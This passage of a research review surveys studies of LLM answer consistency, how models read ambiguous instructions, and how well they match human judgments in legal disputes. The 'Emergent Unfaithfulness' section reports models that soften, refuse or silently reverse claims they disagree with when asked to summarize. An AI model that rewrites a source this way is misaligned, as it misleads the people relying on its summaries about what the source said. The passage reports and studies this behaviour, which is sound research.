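Even the comparison between models is tentative, because it involves only ten models, which differ in many other ways. The link was also much weaker without one test, which asks a model to write a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judge that work. A model that tends to say yes will also approve its own work more often and so look consistent, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate this tendency from consistent use of a concept. Their results are a reason not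 to choose a model for its self-consistency alone, but they don't show that consistency causes mistakes.

### How much a stable answer is worth

Several of these studies include enough detail to calculate likelihood ratios. The table gives the ratio for stable answers. Its last column gives the ratio for unstable answers, which is how many times as common they were among wrong answers as among right ones. The studies define stability differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

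| Study and model | Right answers that were stable | Wrong answers that were stable | Evidence for a stable answer | Evidence against an unstable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, GPT-4.1 on GPQA | 83% | 71% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA | 76% | 46% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, both models | 92.5% | 60.2% | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Mehta, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 61% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
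| Mehta, GPT-5 | 76% | 46% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Mehta, Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 32% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Mehta, Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 25% | 1.3 | 1.1 |

All the ratios are above 1, so in every row stable answers were more likely to be right than unstable ones. For every model except Llama, instability was stronger evidence of a wrong answer than stability was of a right one. This must happen whenever the stable shares of right and wrong answers add up to more than 100%, because an unstable answer is more informative when most answers are stable. Llama's agents rarely repeated their steps even when they were right, so their inconsistency was only weak evidence of a wrong answer.

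In the finance tests, about one in three unstable answers was wrong, compared with about one in 17 stable ones. Someone with time to check only a tenth of the answers would find about 40% of the errors by checking unstable ones, compared with about 10% by choosing at random.

Agreement can also save money. In Ding's simulation, an early-stopping rule similar to Mouzouni's needed about 20 runs per question instead of 50 and left the error rate unchanged. But sending low-agreement questions to a larger model reached at most 36% accuracy on GPQA, while using mini for every question reached 40%.

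The strongest evidence that agreement indicates correctness comes from Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. A randomly chosen right answer had higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one 81% to 96% of the time, counting ties as half. The figures were highest on a set of math problems with open answers, where wrong answers can vary more. They were slightly lower with reasoning than without it.

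Agreement can rank answers this well and still leave many stable errors, because the ranking compares right and wrong answers on average, and a wrong answer can still have perfect agreement. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers with stronger signs of confidence, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset gave a statistically significant improvement over plain voting.

### Results on newer models

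Ding's main study did not include models trained to reason before answering, which are now standard. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) asked eight such models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, five times each. The six stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions.

The counts for GPT-5 don't fit well with Ku's description of the remaining errors as mostly the same wrong answer five times out of five. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and a majority vote corrected 18 of them without turning any right answers wrong, so most of those errors were unstable. Claude Opus 4 gained less, with 13 corrections and 4 right answers lost. Both models were already more than 97% accurate, so voting could add only a percentage point or two.

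The order of the options mattered far less than it did for GPT-4.1. Shuffling them changed whether GPT-5 was right on only five of the 1,037 questions. Changing the prompt, for example by telling the model to act as an expert instructor, also had almost no effect on accuracy. The LSAT questions were much easier for these models than GPQA was for GPT-4.1, so the improvement may be partly due to the easier test.

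A small check on newer Claude models gave results closer to those for GPT-4.1. Ding asked Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the same 48 GPQA questions ten times each. Opus, the largest, had high agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Of Sonnet's high-agreement answers, 20% were wrong. Sonnet was also slightly more accurate overall, at 63% against 58% for Opus, but the difference is only two or three questions.

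The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The stronger models probably make fewer mistakes on the same exams, but it is unclear whether they repeat a larger share of the mistakes they still make. The results so far are mixed. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama families repeated a larger share of their mistakes, but most of GPT-5's first-run errors on the LSAT disappeared in a vote.

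### From exam questions to instructions

Exam results show that a model can give the same wrong answer dozens of times, and that rewording the question or asking another model doesn't always reveal the error. They also measure how often this happens, which a few striking examples could not.

But models often give wrong exam answers for reasons other than misreading the question. The model that chose aluminum understood that the question asked for the lightest structural metal but had a false belief about metals. A finance model may understand a question and still make an arithmetic mistake. These studies count such errors together with real misreadings, so they don't measure how often a model misinterprets a question.

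The reversed finance questions come closer to testing interpretation, because a model that overlooks the reversal has misread the question. So do the 404 reading-comprehension questions in Ku's LSAT set, which ask what a passage means. GPT-5 answered 98.5% of those correctly.

Exam writers also try to make sure that only one answer is defensible and that the passage contains the information needed to find it. People who write instructions for an assistant rarely take such care, and the assistant gets no list of readings to consider. A model could answer every reading-comprehension question correctly and still remove the wrong customers, so the shop owner can't use a likelihood ratio of 1.5 from finance exams to judge how far to trust a stable mailing list.

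## Experiments with unclear instructions

In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) tested separately how models read a question and how well they answered it, to distinguish misreadings from gaps in knowledge.

### Scoring the reading apart from the answer

One paper studies systems in which one model passes instructions to another. In its example, a hospital triage system tells a model to "prioritise urgent cases", and the model could take "urgent" to mean the worst symptoms or the least time left.

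Their tests used simpler messages, namely 6,629 factual questions from six public collections. Five open models received every question, and the test had three steps:

1. The model sees the question with three options: a description of the intended task, a description of a similar but different task, and "none of these". It picks the one that matches the question.
2. It does this six times in separate sessions, with new wording and a new order of options each time. The share of wrong picks is its misreading rate for that question.
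3. In another session, the model simply answers the question without seeing the options. Software passes the answer if it contains an accepted name or value.

The similar task was often to give the category of the answer rather than the specific answer the question asked for. For a question about a fashion designer, that would mean saying what kind of thing the answer is instead of naming the designer.

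| Model | Misreading rate | Rate when the intended task was not the last option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 10.7% | 3.8% |

Most of Nemotron's high rate comes from the order of the options. Nemotron picked the wrong task 24.5% of the time when the intended task came last, compared with 3.8% otherwise. Averaging over six versions could not remove this systematic bias. Without the cases where the intended task came last, the highest rate is about four times the lowest instead of six times.

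In 32% of the cases the model misread, its answer still passed the check. A developer who looked only at the answers would count these cases as successes.

The same figures also cast some doubt on the reading test. When models picked the intended task, their answers passed about 41% of the time, not much more than 32%. A model that misread a question as asking for a category should seldom name the right designer, so some of the wrong picks were probably mistakes in the multiple-choice test rather than misreadings. The answer check is also lenient, since it can pass an answer that merely mentions the right name.

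### Stable totals and repeated errors

Yang and colleagues ran the whole test five times at temperature zero, and each collection's misreading rate stayed within 0.07 percentage points. These stable rates don't directly show that the models misread the same questions each time, because different sets of misread questions can produce the same rate.

The size of the variation offers a clue, though. The smallest collection produced about 6,570 picks, of which 5.5% were wrong. If the errors had fallen on random questions in each run, the rate would typically have strayed from its average by

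$$\sqrt{\frac{0.055 \times 0.945}{6570}} \approx 0.0028$$

or almost 0.3 percentage points. The actual variation was much smaller, so most of the same picks probably went wrong each time. That is also what temperature zero should produce.

But repeating the test can't show whether a wrong pick was a real misreading, because Nemotron's trouble with the last option would recur just as consistently.

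Rewriting the questions reduced misreadings. In a further test on 1,579 questions, another model rewrote each one, usually by adding a line such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer." The average misreading rate fell from 4.2% to 2.3%, and all five models improved. The share of failed answers fell only from 59.3% to 58.3%, mostly because these models failed far more often from lack of knowledge or skill than from misreading.

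These questions had known answers and mostly plain meanings. Yang and colleagues had a model judge which questions could have several interpretations, and its judgments predicted misreadings barely better than chance. Ambiguous requests need a different kind of test.

### Open questions that models settle anyway

For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 questions about social situations where the evidence supports several readings and nobody can check which is right. In one, a woman laughs all evening at everything the narrator says, then says goodbye without mentioning another meeting. Others concern a cold supervisor or a friend who hasn't repaid a debt. In March 2025 they asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each question once.

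A response counted as keeping the uncertainty only if it acknowledged that the matter was unresolved, did not settle on one reading and gave no advice that assumed one. The paper reports that 9 of the 72 responses met all three conditions. When asked about the woman who laughed, Gemini replied that "there's a strong possibility she's interested in seeing you again".

The counts for each model imply an even lower number. All 24 Gemini responses and 23 of the 24 GPT-4o responses gave advice that assumed one reading. Of Claude's 24 responses, 22 used cautious words such as "maybe" but still favored one reading. At most three of the 72 responses did neither.

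The standard is strict, however. One response counted against Gemini because it recommended a gentle conversation about the unpaid debt, though that advice might be sensible whether the friend had forgotten or was avoiding payment. The first author coded all the responses, and how often a second person would have agreed is unknown. The instructions also described the task as helping someone interpret an ambiguous situation, which points out the ambiguity but also encourages an interpretation.

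Each model answered each question only once, so the study doesn't measure stability under resampling. It comes close to testing rewording, because half the questions came from a person in the situation and half from an outsider describing a comparable one. The models built on the narrator's own suspicion in 13 of 36 first-person cases and 7 of 36 third-person cases. They replaced it with a different confident reading in 3 first-person cases and 6 third-person cases. These small counts are weak evidence that a model's reading depends partly on who tells the story.

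Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this behavior "ambiguity collapse" in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. It occurs when a model picks one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle its meaning. The definition excludes words whose context clearly fixes the meaning. It would cover "inactive customers" if the shop's marketing and accounts staff used the phrase differently and had never agreed on a meaning.

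One example comes from Iowa, where a law prohibited school library books that depict "sex acts". In 2023 a school district used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue instead of having people review each book. Each answer depended on the model's interpretation of what counts as a depiction.

They attribute the collapse to pressures in how developers train and deploy models and in how people use them. Preference training, which can narrow a model's answers, is a likely example. They group the harms by who or what they affect:

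- **The person asking** loses a chance to think. A tutoring chatbot gave one settled meaning for the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, a symbol that students could have worked out for themselves.
- **The answer** can contain the model's values in place of the user's. An employer who asks for the most "qualified" applicants gets a ranking based on criteria they never chose.
- **The wider language** can become more uniform when people reuse a model's output and its reading becomes the standard one.

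Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions settle ambiguities all the time, but they consider models different because one system answers enormous numbers of people, who often treat its answer as final. A court gives reasons, and the losing side can appeal, but a chatbot's reading usually comes with no such procedure. They accept that a model must often choose one reading to be useful, and object only when the choice causes harm. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often such harm occurs.

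### Recognizing an ambiguity and asking about it

A model that gives only one reading may have found no other, or it may have been able to produce several. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to tell these cases apart with 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA collection. People had labelled 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

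Ten models took two tests on the same questions. In one, they answered the questions. In the other, they judged whether each question was ambiguous, explained why and listed any possible interpretations. When answering, the models asked for clarification on only 0.2% to 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, although nine of the ten called more than half of those questions ambiguous in the other test. The table shows six of the models.

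| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

The middle column weakens the claim that the models knew which questions were ambiguous. Qwen2.5 14B labeled clear and ambiguous questions as ambiguous at almost the same rate, so its judgments barely distinguished the two. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, with a gap of about 24 points between the two rates. They recognized some ambiguities but almost never asked about them.

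The two tests also set different tasks. The judging prompt defined ambiguity and requested a list of interpretations, which may have encouraged models to find some. The other prompt requested an answer, so a model that answered was following instructions. The gap therefore shows that a model that can spot an ambiguity won't necessarily ask about it, but it doesn't show that the model detected the ambiguity while answering.

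Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification more often than the other models, but its requests did not help identify which questions were ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions and on a slightly smaller share of the ambiguous ones.

Su and Cardie also gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages. The answers became more accurate, but Haiku asked for clarification of ambiguous questions half as often. GPT-4o labeled 62% of these questions ambiguous, down from 80%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat the passages as a sign that a question is answerable, without checking whether it still has several meanings. The newest model tested, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025, so current assistants may ask more often.

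### Looking for intent inside a model

Researchers can also look for a reading that never reaches the answer. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its internal activity. A linear probe is a small, separate program that tries to predict a label from those numbers:

$$P(\text{label} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers, and $w$ and $b$ are weights that the researcher fits on labelled examples. If the probe predicts the labels of new examples well, the internal activity contains information about those labels that a weighted sum can extract. That alone doesn't prove that the model uses the information.

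Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, applied this method to messages from people sharing something they have made. Some want recognition and others want criticism. Both kinds of message end with the same words, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The preceding sentence establishes which they want, because in it the writer either expresses pride and says they rarely share their work, or asks for blunt criticism.

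A probe might learn particular words instead of the intent. Kwon therefore wrote each intent in eight ways, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. A program that used only the words of the message scored 48%, about the same as guessing. The probe scored 100% at its best layer in each of the six models.

In a harder version, the writer only implied the intent, by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for their mother or that it was going in their portfolio. The probe scored 87% to 95%, although the words alone were now enough to score 65%.

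The models' replies matched the intent less well. When people wanted recognition, three models avoided uninvited feedback in only 57% to 65% of cases, while the other three did so in 82% to 93%. Qwen2.5 3B, one of the weaker models, avoided it in 65% of cases when it always chose the most probable token and in 53% to 60% across three sets of randomly sampled runs. Sampling again therefore did little to change how often it gave uninvited feedback.

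To test whether the information could affect behavior, Kwon added a pattern to the model's internal activity while it wrote, a method called steering. The pattern came from a probe at a layer chosen by trial. Steering raised the three weaker models' scores to between 85% and 98%. In tests on two of them, none of 48 random patterns of the same strength had as large an effect.

But steering also suppressed feedback that people had asked for. Two Qwen models gave criticism in response to about 80% of requests for it before steering and about 10% after. Kwon argues that the pattern isn't just a switch for feedback, because it is nearly at right angles to the pattern that best separates replies with and without feedback. Even so, a model steered this way no longer follows the intent of someone who wants criticism. The steering results show that the pattern can control the behavior, but they are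 weaker evidence that the model interpreted the request correctly and failed to act on it.

The results were also less clear when people wanted either sympathy or a solution. The probe identified which one they wanted 71% to 86% of the time, but steering had no more effect than random patterns did.

A probe can find the writer's intent only if the text contains a clue to it, as all of Kwon's messages did. The instruction "Remove the inactive customers from the mailing list" contains no clue that the owner means closed accounts. A perfect probe might show that the assistant represents both meanings, but it couldn't show which one she had in mind.

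### A default that overrides the task

A model can also depart from a clear instruction. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize documents that made either a true or a false claim. A faithful summary reports the claim either way, and the model may add a separate note saying it disagrees.

The experiment uses 940 pairs of specially written documents. Both versions in a pair have the same structure and style and present their claim as the result of a large study. One version confirms what the model presumably believes, and the other opposes it. The main measure is the difference in the share of faithful summaries between the two versions.

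All 22 model versions summarized documents that opposed their beliefs less faithfully than documents that confirmed them, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully summarizing 99% of confirming documents and 67% of opposing ones. Some models refused the task or softened the claim. Others reversed the claim without saying so, which would make a reader believe the source had claimed the opposite. On subjective topics such as politics, where a model is less likely to hold a firm belief, the average gap was close to zero.

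The changes tended to move the summary towards what the model would presumably have rated as true, which reveals a systematic bias. The experiment did not test resampling, because the models wrote one summary per document, always choosing the most probable token. The silent reversals may be less common in ordinary use. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models wrote unfaithful direct summaries 37% to 46% of the time, mostly by softening the claims. Only 2 of 4,592 responses, including those with written reasoning, silently reversed a claim.

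Zahraei and colleagues attribute the gap to alignment training, the part of post-training that makes models safer and more helpful. Their best evidence comes from models whose developers published a copy after each training stage. In these models, the gap grew sharply after DPO, a form of preference training.

| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
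| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

A direct test of safety training gave a weaker result. It compared models trained for the test with and without the safety data, keeping everything else the same. After DPO, the overall gap was 21.8 points with the safety data and 20.2 without it. Removing the safety data improved faithfulness by 7.5 points on safety-related documents but made it slightly worse on factual and math documents. Safety data therefore explains part of the problem on sensitive topics but very little of the overall gap.

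The average gap was 17 points for documents with false facts or faulty math and 31 for safety-related documents. A model that corrects a sum in a document it was asked to summarize is probably replacing the source's claim with what it learned elsewhere, since the correction doesn't protect anyone from harm.

In another experiment, they rebuilt the preference data so that faithful summaries of opposing documents were the preferred answers. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Preference data can therefore control much of this behavior, though training a model to write faithful summaries would probably narrow the gap whatever had caused it. They suggest that the gap arises because ordinary preference data penalizes faithful summaries of false claims. But Tulu 3's reward model scored the faithful summary higher in 79% of the safety-related pairs they tested, compared with 97% on subjective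 topics.

The evidence supports the claim that post-training enlarges the gap, and preference training appears to have the biggest effect. It doesn't show that safety training is the main cause. Zahraei and colleagues note that they also can't separate the effect of DPO from the effect of the data, because they did not train models with other methods on the same data.

### The case for a default

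When an instruction leaves something open, a model has to choose an interpretation or ask, and asking has drawbacks. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged one of Su and Cardie's questions ambiguous, it would have asked about roughly 460 ambiguous questions and 260 clear ones, so more than a third of its requests would have been unnecessary. Constant requests for clarification annoy people, who may then start answering carelessly, although none of these experiments measured that.

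Whether a question is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the default reading is right, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong one and $c$ the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

If the default is right for 60% of owners, a question is worth asking when a mistake would be more than 2.5 times as bad as the interruption. If the default is right for 98%, a mistake would have to be more than 50 times as bad. An assistant has little reason to ask before changing a mailing list it can restore with one click, but a much better reason to ask before permanently erasing the customers' records.

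Yang and colleagues tested a similar rule between models. Before wording a message, the sending model could ask the receiving model a test question to see how it tended to respond. Asking every time lowered the misreading rate only from 3.84% to 3.80%, too little to justify the penalty they had set for each question. Asking only when the reply seemed likely to change the message, in 18% of cases, lowered it to 3.79%. These gains are tiny, and the questions went to the receiver, not to the author of a request, so the result is little guide to how often an assistant should question a person. It does show that asking selectively can work better than always asking or never asking.

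A predictable default is also useful because people can learn it, even when it is the wrong reading. If the assistant always removes customers who have stopped buying, the owner can discover this once and write "closed accounts" from then on. If it switched between the two readings, she would have to check every list. In the same way, someone who knows that their scale adds two kilos can subtract two.

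The owner benefits only if she discovers the default and her correction works. Discovering the default is easier if the assistant states its interpretation. Telling Qwen2.5 3B explicitly what the writer wanted raised Kwon's score from 65% to 93%, but a vague reminder to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

Even an explicit correction can make a model's summaries less faithful. Zahraei and colleagues told models to report a document faithfully without adding their own knowledge or opinions. Most models improved, but on one group of sensitive documents, Gemma 3 12B's share of faithful summaries fell from 87% to 61%. Before this instruction, it had often reported the false claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer. The new instruction ruled out disclaimers, and the model changed the claims more often instead.

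## Comparisons with human readers and judges

Several studies have checked models' readings by giving the same text to a large group of people. Much of this work uses legal disputes.

### Insurance disputes in nine forms

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) used 138 short insurance disputes. In one, a minor accident damages the GPS device in Steve's car, and his policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)". In an earlier survey, 1,338 native English speakers in the US had judged whether the policy covered the claim, answering yes, no or can't decide. About 30 people judged each dispute.

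The 15 models are now old. They include GPT-2 from 2019, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, eight versions of Llama 3 with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and small OLMo, Gemma and Ministral models. None reasons before answering. The researchers mostly chose models with little training beyond pretraining and learning to follow instructions. They wanted to test what Judge Newsom suggested in the Snell case, that models can predict how people ordinarily use words because they have trained on so much text.

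The researchers set the temperature to zero, so they learned nothing about resampling. Instead, they asked about each dispute in nine forms, leaving the policy and the facts unchanged. This is how the forms would look for a policyholder named John:

| Question | Answer that means "covered" |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Yes |
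| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes |
| Is John not covered? | No |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | No |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | No |
| A. John is covered. B. John is not covered. | A |
| A. John is not covered. B. John is covered. | B |

The 15 models and 138 disputes made 2,070 combinations, and in all but nine of them the model's verdict changed at least once across the nine forms. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, switching from "agree that John is covered" to "agree that John is not covered" moved the share of "covered" verdicts by about 45 percentage points.

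The nine forms are a harsh test. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that people also struggle with double negatives such as "disagree that John is not covered". The survey used only one form, so nobody knows how often people would have contradicted themselves. Without the four forms that most often produced a verdict different from the rest, models gave the same verdict on every form in about a third of the combinations, and GPT-4 did so in 92 of the 138 disputes.

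Some of the inconsistency probably comes from models favoring a particular answer word, whatever interpretation it implies. A model that always answered "yes" or "A" would reach "covered" in five of the nine forms of the question and "not covered" in the other four. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes, which is consistent with this habit. It may have chosen the same word very consistently, but whether that word meant "covered" or "not covered" depended on the form of the question.

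Supporters of legal uses of AI object to some of these studies. Jonathan Choi had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that the answers varied considerably. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) replies that Choi measured the spread of the answers, but the legally important measure is how often the final verdict flips. The objection is fair, because a model that moves from 90% to 70% in favor of "covered" still gives the same verdict. But Purushothama and colleagues did count verdicts and found that they flipped often.

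### Models that work like stopped clocks

When asked the question in its plainest form, six of the 15 models each gave the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and three of them did so on all 138. Purushothama and colleagues compare these models to stopped clocks, because a model that repeats one answer will still sometimes be right.

Most of the people surveyed favored coverage in 84 disputes and opposed it in the other 54. Three Llama models each gave a single answer to every dispute, regardless of the facts. Both 1-billion-parameter models always answered "covered", which matched the majority 61% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions always answered "not covered", which matched the majority 39% of the time.

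Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side gives each answer. A model that always answers "covered" has a kappa of zero because both rates are 61%. A model that always answers "not covered" also has a kappa of zero.

The table compares stability with closeness to people's answers for six of the models. The second column counts the disputes where a model gave the same verdict in all five easier forms. The last column gives $R^2$ for the form in which each model came closest to people's answers. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in people's answers across disputes that is explained by a straight-line fit to the model's probabilities.

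| Model | Unanimous in five forms, of 138 | "Covered" in the plain form, of 138 | Best $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 109 | 138 | 0.01 |
| Llama 70B | 95 | 28 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-trained | 82 | 131 | 0.06 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-trained | 21 | 59 | 0.52 |
| Llama 1B, instruction-trained | 0 | 138 | 0.01 |

The smallest Llama model was the most stable of the 15 models, but its probabilities had almost no relation to people's answers, so choosing a model by stability would have meant choosing one of the worst. The instruction-trained Llama 70B was among the least stable, yet it matched people more closely than any other model except GPT-4.

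A model's probabilities can also contain information that its verdicts don't show. In one form, the instruction-trained Llama 70B answered "not covered" for nearly every dispute, but its probability of "covered" still tended to be higher when more people favored coverage.

### How close the best model came

GPT-4's answers came closest to people's. With the best cut-off for its probabilities, it matched the majority in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% somewhat overstates its agreement with people, because the researchers used the survey results to set the cut-off.

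Eric Martínez found something similar using disputes from real court cases. GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of the disputes, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez concludes that models can track public opinion at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge shouldn't rely on a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning of its errors. They disagree mainly about whether to compare a model with actual judges or with the accuracy a court ought to require.

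One of GPT-4's clearest errors concerns Belinda, a sculptor who fills her bathtub with paint. The tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people did, presumably because paint isn't water.

The comparison may be unfair because the survey asked people whether the policy covered the claim, while GPT-4's prompt told it to consider only how people would understand "internal source". A bathtub inside the house is arguably an internal source, so GPT-4's answer to this narrower question may have been reasonable.

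Newer models may give more stable answers without agreeing much more with people. In a follow-up study, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider collected new human judgments and tested GPT-5. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes in the prompt when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's.

### When the public is divided

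During a Supreme Court argument, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the best way to settle questions of ordinary meaning might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Suppose 60 of them said yes and 40 said no. A model that output "yes" in every run would match the majority, but anyone who took this consistency as a sign of clear meaning would be misled. Taking the most common output across many runs would also hide the disagreement among the speakers.

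A court may need only the majority's answer. If it also wants to know whether the meaning is clear, the correct description of ordinary usage is the 60/40 split.

To score a model on the split, let $q$ be the share of readers who say yes and $p$ the share of the model's runs that say yes. Pick a reader at random, and let $Y$ be 1 if that reader says yes and 0 otherwise. The average squared gap between $p$ and $Y$ is

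$$q(p-1)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is the model's error about the public. The second comes from readers disagreeing with each other, which no model can remove. With 60% of readers saying yes, the scores are:

| Model's runs that say yes | Matches the majority | Average squared gap | Part due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 60% | Yes | 0.24 | 0 |
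| 50% | Tie | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0% | No | 0.60 | 0.36 |

By this score, a model that splits its answers evenly describes the public much better than one that always answers yes, even though an even split can't be used to predict the majority.

The measured split among human readers has its own margin of error. With 30 readers and a true split of 60/40, chance typically moves the result by about nine percentage points. Reducing this to three points takes about 270 readers. The score also needs to cover many questions, because a model that always predicted a 60/40 split would score well on questions where that was the true split.

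GPT-4 seems to have overstated how much people agreed. The best-fit line for its results has a slope of 0.26, whereas a perfect match with people would give 0.5. According to that line, when GPT-4 gave "not covered" all of its probability, about 30% of people answered "covered". Rerunning GPT-4 on such a case at temperature 1 would have produced "not covered" nearly every time and wouldn't have revealed that minority. The survey's original researchers had found a related problem in InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, which predicted more agreement among people than there was. Showing it a few examples reduced the problem.

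### From "vehicle" to reasonable delays

*Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (Engel and McAdams, 2024) was an early attempt to compare the whole distribution of a model's replies with that of people's. Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5 whether the word "vehicle" includes various objects, such as a bus, a bicycle and a skateboard, and ran each prompt 100 times. They compared the replies with Kevin Tobia's survey of more than 2,800 English speakers. They argued that a range of replies is better evidence of meaning than the model's single best answer, and chose GPT-3.5 over the newer GPT-4 for that reason.

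The spread of a model's answers across runs depends on the temperature setting, which has nothing to do with how divided the public is. This is a problem for any study that compares the two. If they match at one setting, researchers still need to check the match on other words before using the model's runs as a substitute for a survey.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) reports a much larger comparison with more recent models. The researchers asked 26 models 25 questions about reasonable amounts, 20 times each, and put the same questions to 500 people. Half of the people gave a reasonable amount and the rest gave an ideal one. The questions included how long a traffic stop should last and how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. Law often uses "reasonable" as a standard, which leaves room for judgment, unlike a rule such as a speed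 limit.

Three tests compare human and model answers, because the answers can differ in several ways. The first compares how widely the answers spread. The second measures the largest gap between the share of human answers and the share of model answers that fall at or below the same number. For lawyers' hourly fees, that gap was 75 percentage points. The third estimates how often a random model answer would exceed a random human one. For the detention of immigrants, the estimate was 94% of the time.

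Spread is the median distance from the median answer, so about half the answers lie within that distance. After a correction for multiple tests, the spread of model and human answers differed on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers were more uniform. On the landlord notice question, for example, most models answered 24 hours. The table shows five questions where the typical model and human answers differed.

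| Question | People's median | Models' median | People's spread | Models' spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 5 | 2 |
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 | 0 |
| Chance that a polluting company pollutes again | 50% | 30% | 25 | 10 |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 4 | 4 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days | 8 | 60 |

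The models agreed closely on how much a carmaker should spend on safety, but most people favored a much higher figure. On immigrant detention, the models varied more than people did and were further from people's typical answer. How much the 26 models' answers vary therefore doesn't show whether they match the public's.

Patel and colleagues still conclude that models broadly track people's judgments, because the models' answers often fell within the human range. On two questions, about construction delays and inappropriate comments at work, none of the three tests showed a significant difference. The models received almost no context and were told not to reason, so the results may not apply to detailed cases.

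Models may also resemble some people more than others. Across the 25 questions, their answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with a university degree. A model could match the average reader fairly well and still tend to miss how a particular group understands a term.

Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) supports a more favorable view. It finds that certain models reproduced the patterns in laypeople's judgments about negligence, consent and contracts, even where these conflict with legal doctrine. In judging negligence, for example, both laypeople and the models gave more weight to social norms than to economic costs. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) likewise argues that models show some competence in applying rules and haven't simply memorized answers.

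But Arbel found that effects were often stronger or weaker in models than in people. For instance, models were even more sensitive than people to social norms in negligence cases. A regulator could use such a model to judge which of two warnings people will notice more, but it would be less reliable for estimating how many people will notice either one.

### GPT-4o and a war crimes appeal

Comparisons with judges make a stronger case for consistency, because a judge who decides identical cases differently treats someone unfairly. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago took two experiments that had been run on American federal judges and repeated them with AI models.

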